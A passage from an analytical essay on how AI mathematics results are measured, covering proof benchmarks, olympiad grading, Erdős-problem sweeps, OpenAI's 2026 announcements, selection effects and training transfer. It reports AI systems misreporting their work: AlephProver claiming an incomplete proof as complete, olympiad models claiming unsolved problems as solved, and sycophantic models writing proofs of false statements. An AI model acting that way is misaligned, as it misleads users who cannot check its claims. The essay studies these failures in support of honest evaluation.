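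### Eight months later

The current version of Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) uses a private set of 100 problems. By 29 October 2026, three Claude models and AlephProver, a specialized system from Logical Intelligence, had solved all of them. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5 each missed one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got its perfect score in under six minutes and for $0.56 per problem.

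Vals AI warns that scores from different versions aren't comparable, so the rise from 33.5% to 100% isn't a precise measure of progress. Comparing models on the October version is more reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February, solves 26% of the problems in that version, and Gemini 4 Argon solves 99%. But newer models don't always do better. Grok 4.7 solves only 26%, compared with 51% for Grok 4.6.

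Perfect scores show that all 100 formal statements are provable, which nobody could assume beforehand, but not that the statements match their English versions. A set that several models solve completely also can't show which of those models is better.

ProofBench accepts proofs that use `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a claim by running compiled code, so it relies on more than the kernel. This rule is looser than the axiom audit of the Riemann proof. Vals AI used to reject such proofs but now accepts them because its instructions to the models had never forbidden the tactic. The change gave seven models one more solved problem each. Under the old rule, some of the entrants at 100% might drop to 99%.

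DeepSeek V4, at the bottom of the table, scores only 16% because it usually runs out of turns without submitting a proof. This isn't abstention, since the model never states that it has no proof. Vals AI describes such models as "unable to stop working". DeepSeek V4's claim precision is high, because nearly every proof it submits is correct. High precision is easier to achieve than it sounds, though, because a model can check its proof in Lean before submitting it.

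Epoch AI, a research institute that republishes the ProofBench results, describes them as a proof success rate with no partial credit. Vals AI ran almost every entrant only once, so the results don't show how much most scores would change on a second run. The exception, AlephProver, ran twice and got the same verdict on 99 of the 100 problems. On its first run, it reported proving all 100, but one proof was incomplete. A user who trusted that report without running Lean would have accepted the incomplete proof.

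The remaining problem comes from a standard algebraic geometry textbook, and AlephProver failed on it three more times with the original $75 limit. It succeeded after Logical Intelligence asked for a $500 limit, and the proof cost $113. Vals AI's notes still describe this as a problem that no language model has proved, but the three that now score 100% must have proved it.

A solve rate depends on the budget. On PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from an American undergraduate competition, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports a perfect score at an average of $73.98 per problem, or about $50,000 in total. The most expensive proof cost $1,468.74. These are the company's own figures. A user with $10 to spend on each problem would probably see a much lower solve rate.

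Internet access also matters. Harmonic's system, Aristotle, scored 86%, but Vals AI couldn't turn off its web search. Aristotle solved all 40 problems on which it didn't search and 46 of the 60 on which it did. A system presumably searches when a problem is hard, so the lower success rate with searching doesn't mean that searching hurts.

### A leaderboard that records only successes

The public leaderboard lean-eval has harder theorems and lets anyone choose a problem and send in a proof. Under Lean's submission rules, a problem counts as solved only if Comparator accepts the proof with both Lean's own checker and nanoda enabled. This is a much stricter test of a single proof than most benchmarks apply.

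Axiom Math's Axiom Prover leads Lean's ranking with 264 problems, which it solved between 29 August and 15 October 2026. Humanifa + GPT 5.6 Sol is just behind with 262. Axiom Prover's list includes Milnor's exotic seven-dimensional sphere and the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which mathematicians proved only in 2025, but also much easier results, such as Pascal's theorem about six points on a conic. In an earlier version of the ranking, ByteDance's Seed Prover was first with 45. Some of the increase may come from new problems, since the organisers accept proposals from the public.

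These scores can't be converted into error rates. Leanprover's *lean-eval-leaderboard* (2026) states that its results log stores only successes, and that a participant without one has no file. A problem stays marked as solved even if a later submission from the same participant fails. The log therefore doesn't show how many attempts Axiom Prover needed for each of the 264 problems it solved.

The organisers may have some of the missing data. Since September, a new submission service has archived every request before evaluating it and kept the failures. But participants can run the same checks on their own computers first, so most failed proofs probably never reach the service.

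It is also unclear who did the work, because participants type in the model's name themselves and don't have to describe how they produced the proof. "Humanifa + GPT 5.6 Sol" could cover anything from a single prompt to weeks of human guidance.

The choice of problems puts Aristotle at a disadvantage. The organiser who prepared many of them explains on Lean's welcome page that he typically dropped a problem if Aristotle could solve it with a single query. For example, if he started with 1,000 candidates and dropped 700 that Aristotle solved this way, and Aristotle later solved 60 of the remaining 300, its solve rate would be 20% on the benchmark and 76% on the original pool.

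FormalProofBench has a milder version of this effect because it looked for problems that would challenge a capable model of late 2025. That choice partly explains its low scores at launch.

### Right answers from wrong arguments

Many mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer. The best-known hard one is Epoch AI's FrontierMath, where each answer is a number or another object that a program can check. This takes little effort and avoids the difficulties of refereeing, but it doesn't check the argument behind the answer.

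An invalid method can produce a correct answer. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but doing the same in 26/63 gives 2/3, which is wrong. On a harder problem, a model can use a computer to work out a few small cases, then guess the correct general formula without being able to explain why it holds. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* calls final answers a limited proxy for reasoning for this reason. A model's solve rate on FrontierMath is therefore likely to be higher than the rate at which it could prove its answers.

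The answer key can also be wrong. In 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems. Some of these errors may not have affected the answers, but where the key was wrong, a model that solved the problem correctly was marked wrong. If 10% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a perfect solver scores 90%, and a reader would attribute the missing 10% to the solver.

Formal benchmarks don't need an answer key, because the kernel checks each proof directly, but some of their problem statements are faulty. A statement that is accidentally false can't be proved, which lowers every honest score, and one that is accidentally trivial raises them.

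### Proofs at the olympiads

Olympiad problems usually ask for a full proof, and human markers score each one out of seven. In early 2025, *Proof or Bluff?*, by Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, marked language models' proofs this way on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 25% of the points, and every other model got less than 5%. Some of these models had done very well on competitions that ask only for answers. The models consistently claimed to have solved the problems, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't.

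The results improved within months. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported 35 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The competition's coordinators marked Google's proofs. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its proofs and published them so that others could check them. Google's score is better evidence because the coordinators didn't work for Google.

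At the 2026 competition, the official graders gave the system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* 30 points out of 42, although the system's own panel had passed all six of its proofs. A team that relied on its own panel might have announced that it had solved all six problems.

Official marks aren't exact either. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, researchers planted errors in solutions to the 2025 American problems and had two people mark each of the 48 results. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Subtle planted errors are probably harder to mark than typical ones, and real olympiads have procedures for settling disagreements. Still, when one AI system leads another by one or two points, the gap may be due more to the markers than to the quality of the proofs.

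### Sweeps over open problems

Competition problems have known solutions, and contestants know that a solution of reasonable length exists, which nobody knows in advance about an open problem. Erdős's collection is convenient for testing systems on open problems because it is public and large enough for a developer to run a system on hundreds of them and count the failures.

In early 2026 Google DeepMind reported the results of running Aletheia on about 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open (Feng et al., *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). An automated verifier reduced the output to 212 candidate solutions, and human experts reached a clear verdict on 200 of them.

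| Outcome | Number | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but only for an unintended or trivial reading of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and meaningful | 13 | 6.5% |

The claim precision is 31.5% if any correct proof counts, and 6.5% if the proof has to answer the question Erdős was asking. Lean would have helped with the 137 wrong proofs, but not necessarily with the 50 correct proofs that didn't answer his question. Those 50 resemble Aristotle's proof for problem 124.

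The system solved 13 of 700 problems, or just under 2%. Eight of the 13 already had solutions in the literature that the database had missed, which leaves five apparently new solutions, or 0.7%. Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. An announcement of five solved Erdős problems would have been accurate, but readers would not have known about the other 695.

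More than two-thirds of the proofs that passed the verifier were still wrong, which fits the previous section's calculation for hard open problems.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős is smaller, with 68 problems, but gives every model the same fixed budget. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or about 3%, and three other models solved none. Across all attempts, AI has solved five, or about 7%. The 3% figure is better for comparing models, while the 7% figure is a better guide to which problems AI can now solve when people keep trying.

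The small difference between Astra's 3% and Aletheia's 2% does not show that little changed during 2026, because the two sets contain different problems, the systems had different budgets, and most of Aletheia's successes were already in the literature. The percentages also depend on when the test takes place. As AI systems solve the easier problems, the remaining ones are harder on average, so a better model could have a lower solve rate on them.

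### Asking for a proof of something false

The claim that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n* holds from 0 to 39 but fails at 40, where the value is 1,681, or 41 × 41. A model asked to prove the claim should refuse and give this counterexample, but a sycophantic model may write an invalid proof instead.

In *BrokenMath* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev used about 500 competition problems to test how often models accept a false statement when asked to prove it. They used a language model to change true statements into plausible false ones, and an expert reviewed the results. GPT-5 did best, but it still accepted the false statement 29% of the time. That model dates from August 2025, so the rate for current models may be very different.

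Such failures are harmless in Lean because the kernel accepts no proof of a false statement, so the model can only fail or prove the opposite. As a result, however, formal benchmarks seldom test whether a model detects false statements. Every statement in ProofBench is provable, so a model that treats every statement as true does not lower its score by doing so. In research the problem is unavoidable, because nobody knows in advance whether a conjecture is true.

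Results on false statements also help to interpret results on true ones. Suppose a model writes a convincing prose proof for 95% of true statements and 29% of false ones. A proof from the model is then only moderate evidence that the statement is true. If half of the statements a user brings are false, about 23% of the model's proofs will be for false statements.

### Giving credit for admitting failure

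On most of these benchmarks, a wrong proof and an admission of failure both score zero, so a model can only gain by submitting something. The instructions for FormalProofBench said that "an imperfect submission beats no submission". In the October version, a model that reaches its final turn can only submit. These rules are sensible for measuring ability, but they discourage a model from admitting that it has failed, which is what a user without a checker would most want it to do.

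Scoring can instead reward a system for withholding doubtful proofs, as First Proof's October round did by penalizing wrong ones. The size of the penalty determines how confident a system should be before it submits a proof. If a correct proof earns one point and a wrong one loses *L* points, a system that assigns its proof probability *p* of being right has an expected gain of *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* from submitting it, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make a system submit only proofs that are at least 90% likely to be right, the penalty has to be nine points.

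With the one-point penalty for wrong answers, Aletheia's 200 assessed candidates score 63 − 137, or −74. The score falls to −174 if only the 13 meaningful proofs count as right. A system that declined to answer every question would have scored zero. Feng and colleagues weren't using this rule. The results are much less useful to someone who can't check the proofs than to someone searching for new mathematics, who may gladly read 200 to find 13.

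First Proof's round had only ten problems. A larger test could also have the system assign a confidence level to each proof. The system is *calibrated* if its proofs at 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, and likewise at other levels. It also has to give its correct proofs higher confidence than its wrong ones, because a system that solves 30% of problems could be perfectly calibrated just by assigning 30% confidence to every proof.

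ProofBench and lean-eval don't collect confidence estimates, and kernel-checked proofs are poorly suited to measuring confidence because a model that has run its proof through Lean already has the result. A better test would have the model write a prose proof and state its confidence before it can use a proof assistant. The proof would then be checked by experts or by careful formalization.

Some omissions would be easy to fix. The ProofBench ranking lists each model's accuracy, cost, token use and time, but not how many proofs it submitted. With that number, readers could calculate each model's claim precision. Running each model ten times on the same 100 problems would show whether it solves the same ones every time. At $0.56 a problem, the nine extra runs of Claude Sonnet 5.5 would cost about $500.

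ProofBench and lean-eval also give the model the formal statement, which in practice often has to be written first. Given a formal statement and a prose proof to follow, Chen and colleagues' system proved about 83% of 248 theorems on the first attempt. When it had to write the formal statements itself, on a different set of problems, only about three in five were faithful. If both rates held for the same problems and the errors were independent, the system would correctly formalize and prove an ordinary-language claim only about half the time.

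## What a single proved theorem says about the system that produced it

Most people hear about AI mathematics through news that a company's model has solved a famous problem, rather than through scores on fixed problem sets. Epoch AI, in *About FrontierMath*, calls such results an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to research mathematics, but finds it hard to tell how common they are among problems that matter.

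Four of OpenAI's announcements between October 2025 and October 2026 differ greatly in who checked the mathematics and what the company disclosed.

### October 2025: ten Erdős problems

AI companies began testing their systems on Erdős's problems largely because of Thomas Bloom, a mathematician whose website lists them, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney gave ChatGPT one of the problems marked "open" on the site, and it found a paper that already contained the answer. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used it to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

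Sellke posted that these problems were "listed as open". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that "open" on Bloom's site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Weil's post has since disappeared.

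GPT-5 had done useful work. The Decoder reports that Tao thinks the most immediate use of AI in mathematics is speeding up tasks such as literature searches. The false claim came from a person who took "open" to mean "unsolved". The episode shows that GPT-5 found ten good references and proved no new theorems, but Weil did not say in his post how many searches had found nothing.

### May 2026: the unit distance problem

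Erdős studied how many pairs of dots can be exactly one centimetre apart when *n* dots are placed on a sheet of paper. A row of dots with one-centimetre gaps gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a large square grid gives nearly 2*n*. By rescaling the grid, Erdős got a number of pairs that grows slightly faster than any fixed multiple of *n*. In 1946 he conjectured that nobody could do much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above 0, every large enough arrangement would have fewer than *n*^(1 + δ) pairs.

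On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found arrangements that exceed this limit. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). The extra factor, *n*^0.014, reaches 2 only when *n* is about 3 × 10²¹, so nobody was likely to find the effect by drawing dots, and finding it took a mathematical argument.

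OpenAI sent the proof privately to outside mathematicians, and nine of them wrote a 19-page companion paper. They included Sawin, Noga Alon, the Fields medallist Tim Gowers and Bloom, who had corrected Weil seven months earlier. Other mathematicians have since built on the result. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five later papers, one of which disproves the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. This later work is a further check on the proof, since people who extend a proof usually have to read it closely.

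The disproof is about as secure as human readers can make it, but much less is public about the search that produced it. OpenAI says it discovered the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model, but doesn't say how many other problems the evaluation included.

### August 2026: ten results for about $2,000

On 1 August OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra in a 249-page document. One is the construction of a group that is not *sofic*, meaning finite groups can't approximate it in a particular way. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each result.

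noze, a technology firm, found no `sorry`, added axioms or `native_decide` in the ten main files. OpenAI also supplied a list of the 12 formal statements that a reader would need to compare with the claims. The same list gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", so peer review had yet to begin.

OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000, or $200 per solution. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, mistook this total for the cost of each solution. More importantly, he noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems it had spent money on without finding a solution. The $2,000 also excludes the cost of training the model and the human work on the manuscripts.

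Specialists then complained about the sources of the proofs. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the proof about packing spheres in high dimensions depends on an argument that OpenAI's paper presented as its own but that came from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator. The key step in the sofic result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". OpenAI had claimed that there had been no progress on the ten problems for at least a decade, but it later changed the wording.

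As in October 2025, the people announcing the results understated how much humans had already done. That doesn't make the theorems false, and a proof checker's kernel can't detect it.

### October 2026: 722 manuscripts

The release of 6 October was much larger, and sources count it differently. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in 372 families. A family can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The number of problems is therefore closer to 372 than to 722. Understanding AI refers to 706 "significant results" but doesn't explain the figure, which also differs from the 719 manuscripts left after three withdrawals.

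On 29 November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the share of main results with a Lean formalization at about 42%, although OpenAI had promised to add more. Coverage is uneven. Chen and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 99 of the 121 problems in theoretical computer science. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Buzzard looked at 30 number theory manuscripts, thought seven were relevant, and found only one that was formally verified.

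OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts on 7 October. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repairing proofs and correcting statements to updating a single citation. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts with detecting the sign error.

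The list of known errors will probably grow. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Finding them requires people who can read the papers. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

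This time OpenAI disclosed that it had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Dividing the 372 families by 4,000 gives about 9%, but that isn't a solve rate, because some families report only partial progress, some of the proofs may be wrong, and the model may have solved other problems that OpenAI considered too minor to publish.

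Claim precision, the share of the model's claimed proofs that are correct, is even harder to work out. More than 3,600 problems produced no published family, and on each of them the model could have admitted failure or presented a bad proof. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems, which would help, but publishing the model's final answers to them would help more.

The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind such results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published ten summaries of the model's reasoning and an average cost per result, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company withheld the prompts and the model's name.

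Several mathematicians also doubted that anybody at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't respond when asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model may have been unusually well suited to solving some of the 4,000 problems.

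### What one success establishes

A correct proof shows that the system can prove such a theorem at least once, given the computing power and human help it had. After May 2026 nobody could reasonably claim that AI systems were incapable of an original result in discrete geometry, however many later attempts failed.

What a proof shows about a system depends on the conditions under which the system produced it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from about 10,000 agents working at once, so a subscriber with one chat window can infer very little from it about what to expect. A result that cost $200 is more informative in this respect, because other people can afford to try the same thing.

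One commentator in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable also proved the existence of non-sofic groups in their ordinary chat interfaces. These proofs came after OpenAI's announcement, so the people prompting the models already knew that such groups exist and that a proof could be found. Still, the proofs suggest that the first success didn't depend on special conditions inside OpenAI.

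A single proved theorem shows that the system succeeded at least once. Inferring an error rate from it is much harder, because companies may leave out failures, pick the problem after seeing the result, help the system, or publish only what has passed a check.

### Missing failures, chosen problems and human help

Suppose a system has a 1% chance of solving any open problem, and a company tries it on 1,000 of them. It will solve about ten. If the company announces those ten and omits the other 990, readers may think the system can solve most problems it is given. But if someone had named ten problems in advance, the chance of the system solving all of them would have been 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion. Readers may not be able to tell from the proofs alone whether the problems were chosen before or after the system tried them.

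The August announcement doesn't help readers tell such cases apart. The $2,000 is the cost of finding the ten solutions, so it would be the same whether Astra had failed on no other problems or on thousands.

Readers who knew the number of failures would still not know which kinds of problems the successes represent. "It seems to do a lot better at certain types of maths than others", Bloom told Physics World. Astra's sofic result drew on two existing papers that nobody had combined in quite this way. A model that is good at finding such combinations could solve several famous problems and still be poor at problems that need a new definition. Its announced theorems would all come from combining existing work, because those are the problems it solved.

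When a person helps a model find a proof, the proof is evidence of what the two can do together. OpenAI's staff guided some of the attempts in First Proof's February round, and Alpöge steered Claude towards the approach that led to the Riemann proof. A user without the same expertise may do much worse with the same model.

In October OpenAI claimed to have removed most of this help, telling Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, said people should treat such claims "as unverified" until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. Exceptions to the usual procedure included a result on the Riemann zeta function whose write-up people had edited for readability.

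### Why a perfect filter hides the error rate

Two hypothetical systems write a Lean proof on every attempt. The first is right half the time, and the second is right once in a thousand attempts. A checker that never makes a mistake verifies every proof, and every formal statement faithfully expresses the intended theorem. Each system keeps going until the checker has accepted ten of its proofs.

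| | Right once in 2 tries | Right once in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed, on average | 20 | 10,000 |
| Proofs rejected, on average | 10 | 9,990 |
| Proofs accepted | 10 | 10 |
| Accepted proofs that are wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that an unchecked proof is right | 50% | 0.1% |

A mathematician who receives the ten accepted proofs can rely on all of them, whichever system wrote them, but she can't tell from their correctness which one did. The systems differ in their rejected proofs, which she never sees, and in the last row, which matters once she gives the system a task the checker can't handle.

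The same point follows from the formula for the share of accepted proofs that are right. Let *p* be the share of attempts that are right, *a* the chance that the checker accepts a right proof, and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Then:

share of accepted proofs that are right = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

With a perfect checker, *f* is 0, so the second term in the denominator is also 0 and the answer is 1 for any *p* above 0, however good or bad the producer is.

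Accepted proofs can provide evidence of a system's reliability if the checker occasionally accepts a wrong one. Suppose the checker accepts every right proof and one wrong proof in 1,000. If one system's proofs are right half the time and another's are right one time in 1,000, then 99.9% of the first system's accepted proofs are right, but only about half of the second's are. A second, more careful check of the accepted proofs would therefore reveal a difference between the systems that a perfect first check would have hidden. This is a poor reason to use an imperfect checker, since it is much simpler to keep the rejected proofs and count them.

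Human checking can filter out failures in the same way. If the outside mathematicians had found the unit distance proof wrong, OpenAI would presumably not have announced it, and the public would not have heard of the attempt. The October proofs were released before anyone had fully checked them, which annoyed mathematicians but is why there are any public errors to examine.

### What a run of clean results can rule out

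Now suppose that nobody filters anything. A tester picks *n* tasks at random, takes whatever the system produces and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *e*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When a system proves one theorem correctly in one attempt, the 95% confidence upper bound on its error rate is 95%. A system that is wrong 95 times in 100 still gets a single task right 5% of the time, so one success can't rule out an error rate that high at that confidence level.

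| Clean results, no failures | Error rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 17 | 16% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

After the first few rows, dividing 3 by *n* gives nearly the same answer. A system that produced ten flawless proofs, the number in the August release, could still have an error rate of one in four.

A similar calculation applies when some attempts succeed and others fail. On FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 problems, or 2.9%, which gives a two-sided 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 10% for the true solve rate. The chance of two or more successes would be roughly 2.5% if the true rate were 0.4%, and the chance of two or fewer would be about the same if it were 10%. The top of the interval is about 25 times the bottom, but the interval at least refers to a known set of problems under known conditions.

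Both calculations assume that the trials are independent and representative of the tasks the reader cares about. The three failures behind the October withdrawals weren't independent, because two of the manuscripts failed by using a construction affected by the error in the third. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch in *‘Give this paper a good review’* that such a cascade wasn't surprising. For statistical purposes, the three failures are closer to one failure than to three, and five correct papers that share a lemma likewise aren't five separate successes.

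Headline results are also unrepresentative, which is the more serious problem. Under the formula, a system with error rate *e* passes one test with probability 1 − *e*. But if a company announces a result only after confirming that it is correct, the announced result will be correct whatever *e* is, so the test rules nothing out. Even the 95% bound for *n* = 1 is too optimistic for such an announcement, and the proper upper bound is just short of 100%.

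A larger sample reduces only random error. Treating the October release as 372 successes in 4,000 independent trials gives a narrow interval for the success rate, from about 8.4% to 10.2%. That interval doesn't account for wrong proofs, partial results that OpenAI counted as successes, or the possibility that the model helped choose the questions.

### Why one hard theorem still counts for a lot

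Most mathematicians would reject this arithmetic's implication that 59 correct answers to school algebra problems are better evidence than the unit distance proof, and they would have good reasons.

A model may have seen an easy problem, or a close variant, hundreds of times in its training data, so even success on a thousand such problems could come from memorization. Nobody had published a disproof of the unit distance conjecture, so the model that disproved it had none to recall. Gowers called the result "a milestone in AI mathematics", and Litt wrote that it was the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself.

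The October 2025 episode showed that a problem can be called "open" just because someone hasn't found the paper that solved it. This is a risk with an obscure question from Erdős's collection, but much less likely with a famous conjecture that specialists have been trying to settle for 80 years, because whoever solved it would have made sure the others heard.

Luck is a poor explanation for a long, correct proof. Suppose a proof needs 100 correct steps, with no chance to go back and fix mistakes. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. To succeed once in 1,000, it needs to get each step right about 93% of the time. Even a single correct proof selected from 1,000 attempts can therefore show that the system reasons fairly well over a few steps, although its other 999 proofs would be wrong. Real systems do go back and fix mistakes,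 so their individual steps may be less reliable than this, but then they must be able to find their own errors.

The October release included a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis but still far beyond earlier results. Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis has since confirmed that the statement is true, but not that OpenAI's argument for it is correct. Fields Medals reward people for their best work, however many mistakes they made elsewhere, so Kontorovich is looking at the right evidence for how capable these models are at their best.

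### Two estimates from the same proof

Bayes' rule clarifies the difference between ability and error rate. The numbers here are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values.

Start with ability. Before the announcement, suppose you give a 10% chance that the system can do original research-level mathematics. If it can, there is a 50% chance that a serious effort will produce a correct proof of some famous open problem. If it can't, there is still a 0.1% chance of an apparent success, through luck or an old proof that everybody had overlooked. After a verified proof, the probability that the system has the ability is:

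(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.001) = 98%

One theorem has raised the estimate from 10% to 98%. If the problem had been obscure, with a 5% chance of an overlooked proof, the estimate would have risen only to 53%, and it would have been sensible to search the literature before drawing conclusions.

The two systems above have different error rates, with one right once in two tries and the other once in a thousand. The company runs its system some number of times on the famous problem, checks every proof perfectly, and announces a correct one if it finds it. If you start out thinking the company is equally likely to have either system, the last column shows how likely you should think it is to have the better one after the announcement.

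| Attempts made | Better system succeeds at least once | Worse system succeeds at least once | Probability that it is the better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 1% | 99% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 10% | 91% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% | 61% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 50% |

The theorem, the proof and the Lean certificate are the same in every row, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many attempts the company made. If it made one, the proof is strong evidence of a low error rate on problems like this one, whereas after 10,000 attempts the estimate stays at its initial 50%.

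That is why OpenAI's claim about single prompts matters so much, and why Sutherland is right to want it tested. A proof of a famous theorem from one prompt would be evidence of the model's error rate as well as its ability, provided that OpenAI hadn't picked it from thousands of single prompts that failed. But OpenAI did select this way, publishing 372 families from about 4,000 problems. Once the model is public, anyone can choose one of the 372 problems, give the model the same prompt 20 times without access to the published solution, and count the wrong proofs.

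## Whether skill at proof goes with reliability elsewhere

Running a model 20 times on one problem and counting the wrong proofs would show how often it fails on that problem, and repeating this on a few hundred problems would show how often it fails at mathematics. But most people want to use the model for something else. Employers hire mathematics graduates for jobs that involve no theorems because they expect someone who can follow a long argument to be good at other things too. That works fairly well with people, but a language model may have learned its mathematics in a very different way.

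A model that is good at proving theorems might also be better at medicine, planning or research. It might also behave better, by reporting honestly on what it did and staying within its instructions. These two claims need separate evidence, because a model could be excellent at contract law and still lie about which clauses it had read.

### Training on mathematics, testing on other subjects

Newer models tend to beat older ones at mathematics, coding and science. That doesn't show that skill in one field produces skill in another, since developers usually give newer models more data and computing power for everything. A more informative test is to train a single model further on mathematics alone and measure how its other scores change.

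*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training Qwen3-14B-Base, a small open model, on the same math problems. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, all of which had reached the right answer. In *reinforcement learning*, it wrote its own solutions and earned a reward whenever the final answer was right. The scores below are averages, in percent, over four tests of each type.

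| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After imitating solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

"Other reasoning" covers science, coding, planning and medical questions. The non-reasoning tests include conversation, following instructions and recognising made-up information. (Huan and colleagues print 60.0 for the reinforcement-learning model's average in other reasoning, but the four scores they list average 51.0.)

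Imitation and reinforcement learning both made the model much better at mathematics, but imitation made it worse elsewhere. Imitation cut the model's score for following instructions from 69% to 42%, while the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 70%. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up information, imitation cut the score from 36% to 2%. HaluEval's questions usually call for a yes or a no, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 2% therefore suggests that the model had largely stopped answering in the required form, which is a serious fault, but not that it believed 98% of falsehoods.

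The gain from imitation in other reasoning is also less impressive than it looks in the table, because almost all of it came from one planning test, where the score rose from 11% to 69%. On the other three tests, the average rose only from 36.6% to 37.5% with imitation, compared with 46.2% with reinforcement learning.

Huan and colleagues summarize the carry-over in a *transferability index*. For each test they divide the change in score by the starting score, and then they average these relative gains within each group:

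index = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tests) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

On the non-reasoning tests, the index is +29 for reinforcement learning and −41 for imitation. Most of the +29 comes from one test of conversational question answering, where the score rose from 10% to 28%, a relative gain of 182%. The relative gains on the other three tests were between 1% and 14%, and without the conversational test the index would be about +5. So reinforcement learning on mathematics did little harm to these other skills, but there is little evidence that it improved them much.

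They also tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that those trained by reinforcement learning consistently carried over more of their skill to other tasks than those trained by imitation. They attribute this to imitation pushing a model further from its original state. This explanation fits their measurements of how much the models' word choices changed, but it fits their measurements of internal activity less well. On the non-reasoning tests, the internal activity of the models in the second and third rows of the table had shifted by 38 and 37 units, yet their scores were 21% and 53%, respectively.

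Reinforcement learning is the more relevant method because a developer would use it to train a model against a checker. But the model was small, dates from 2025, and learned from final answers rather than proofs. Even the non-reasoning tests have answer keys, so the results can't show whether mathematical training helps with work that nobody can mark automatically.

### Research questions without an answer key

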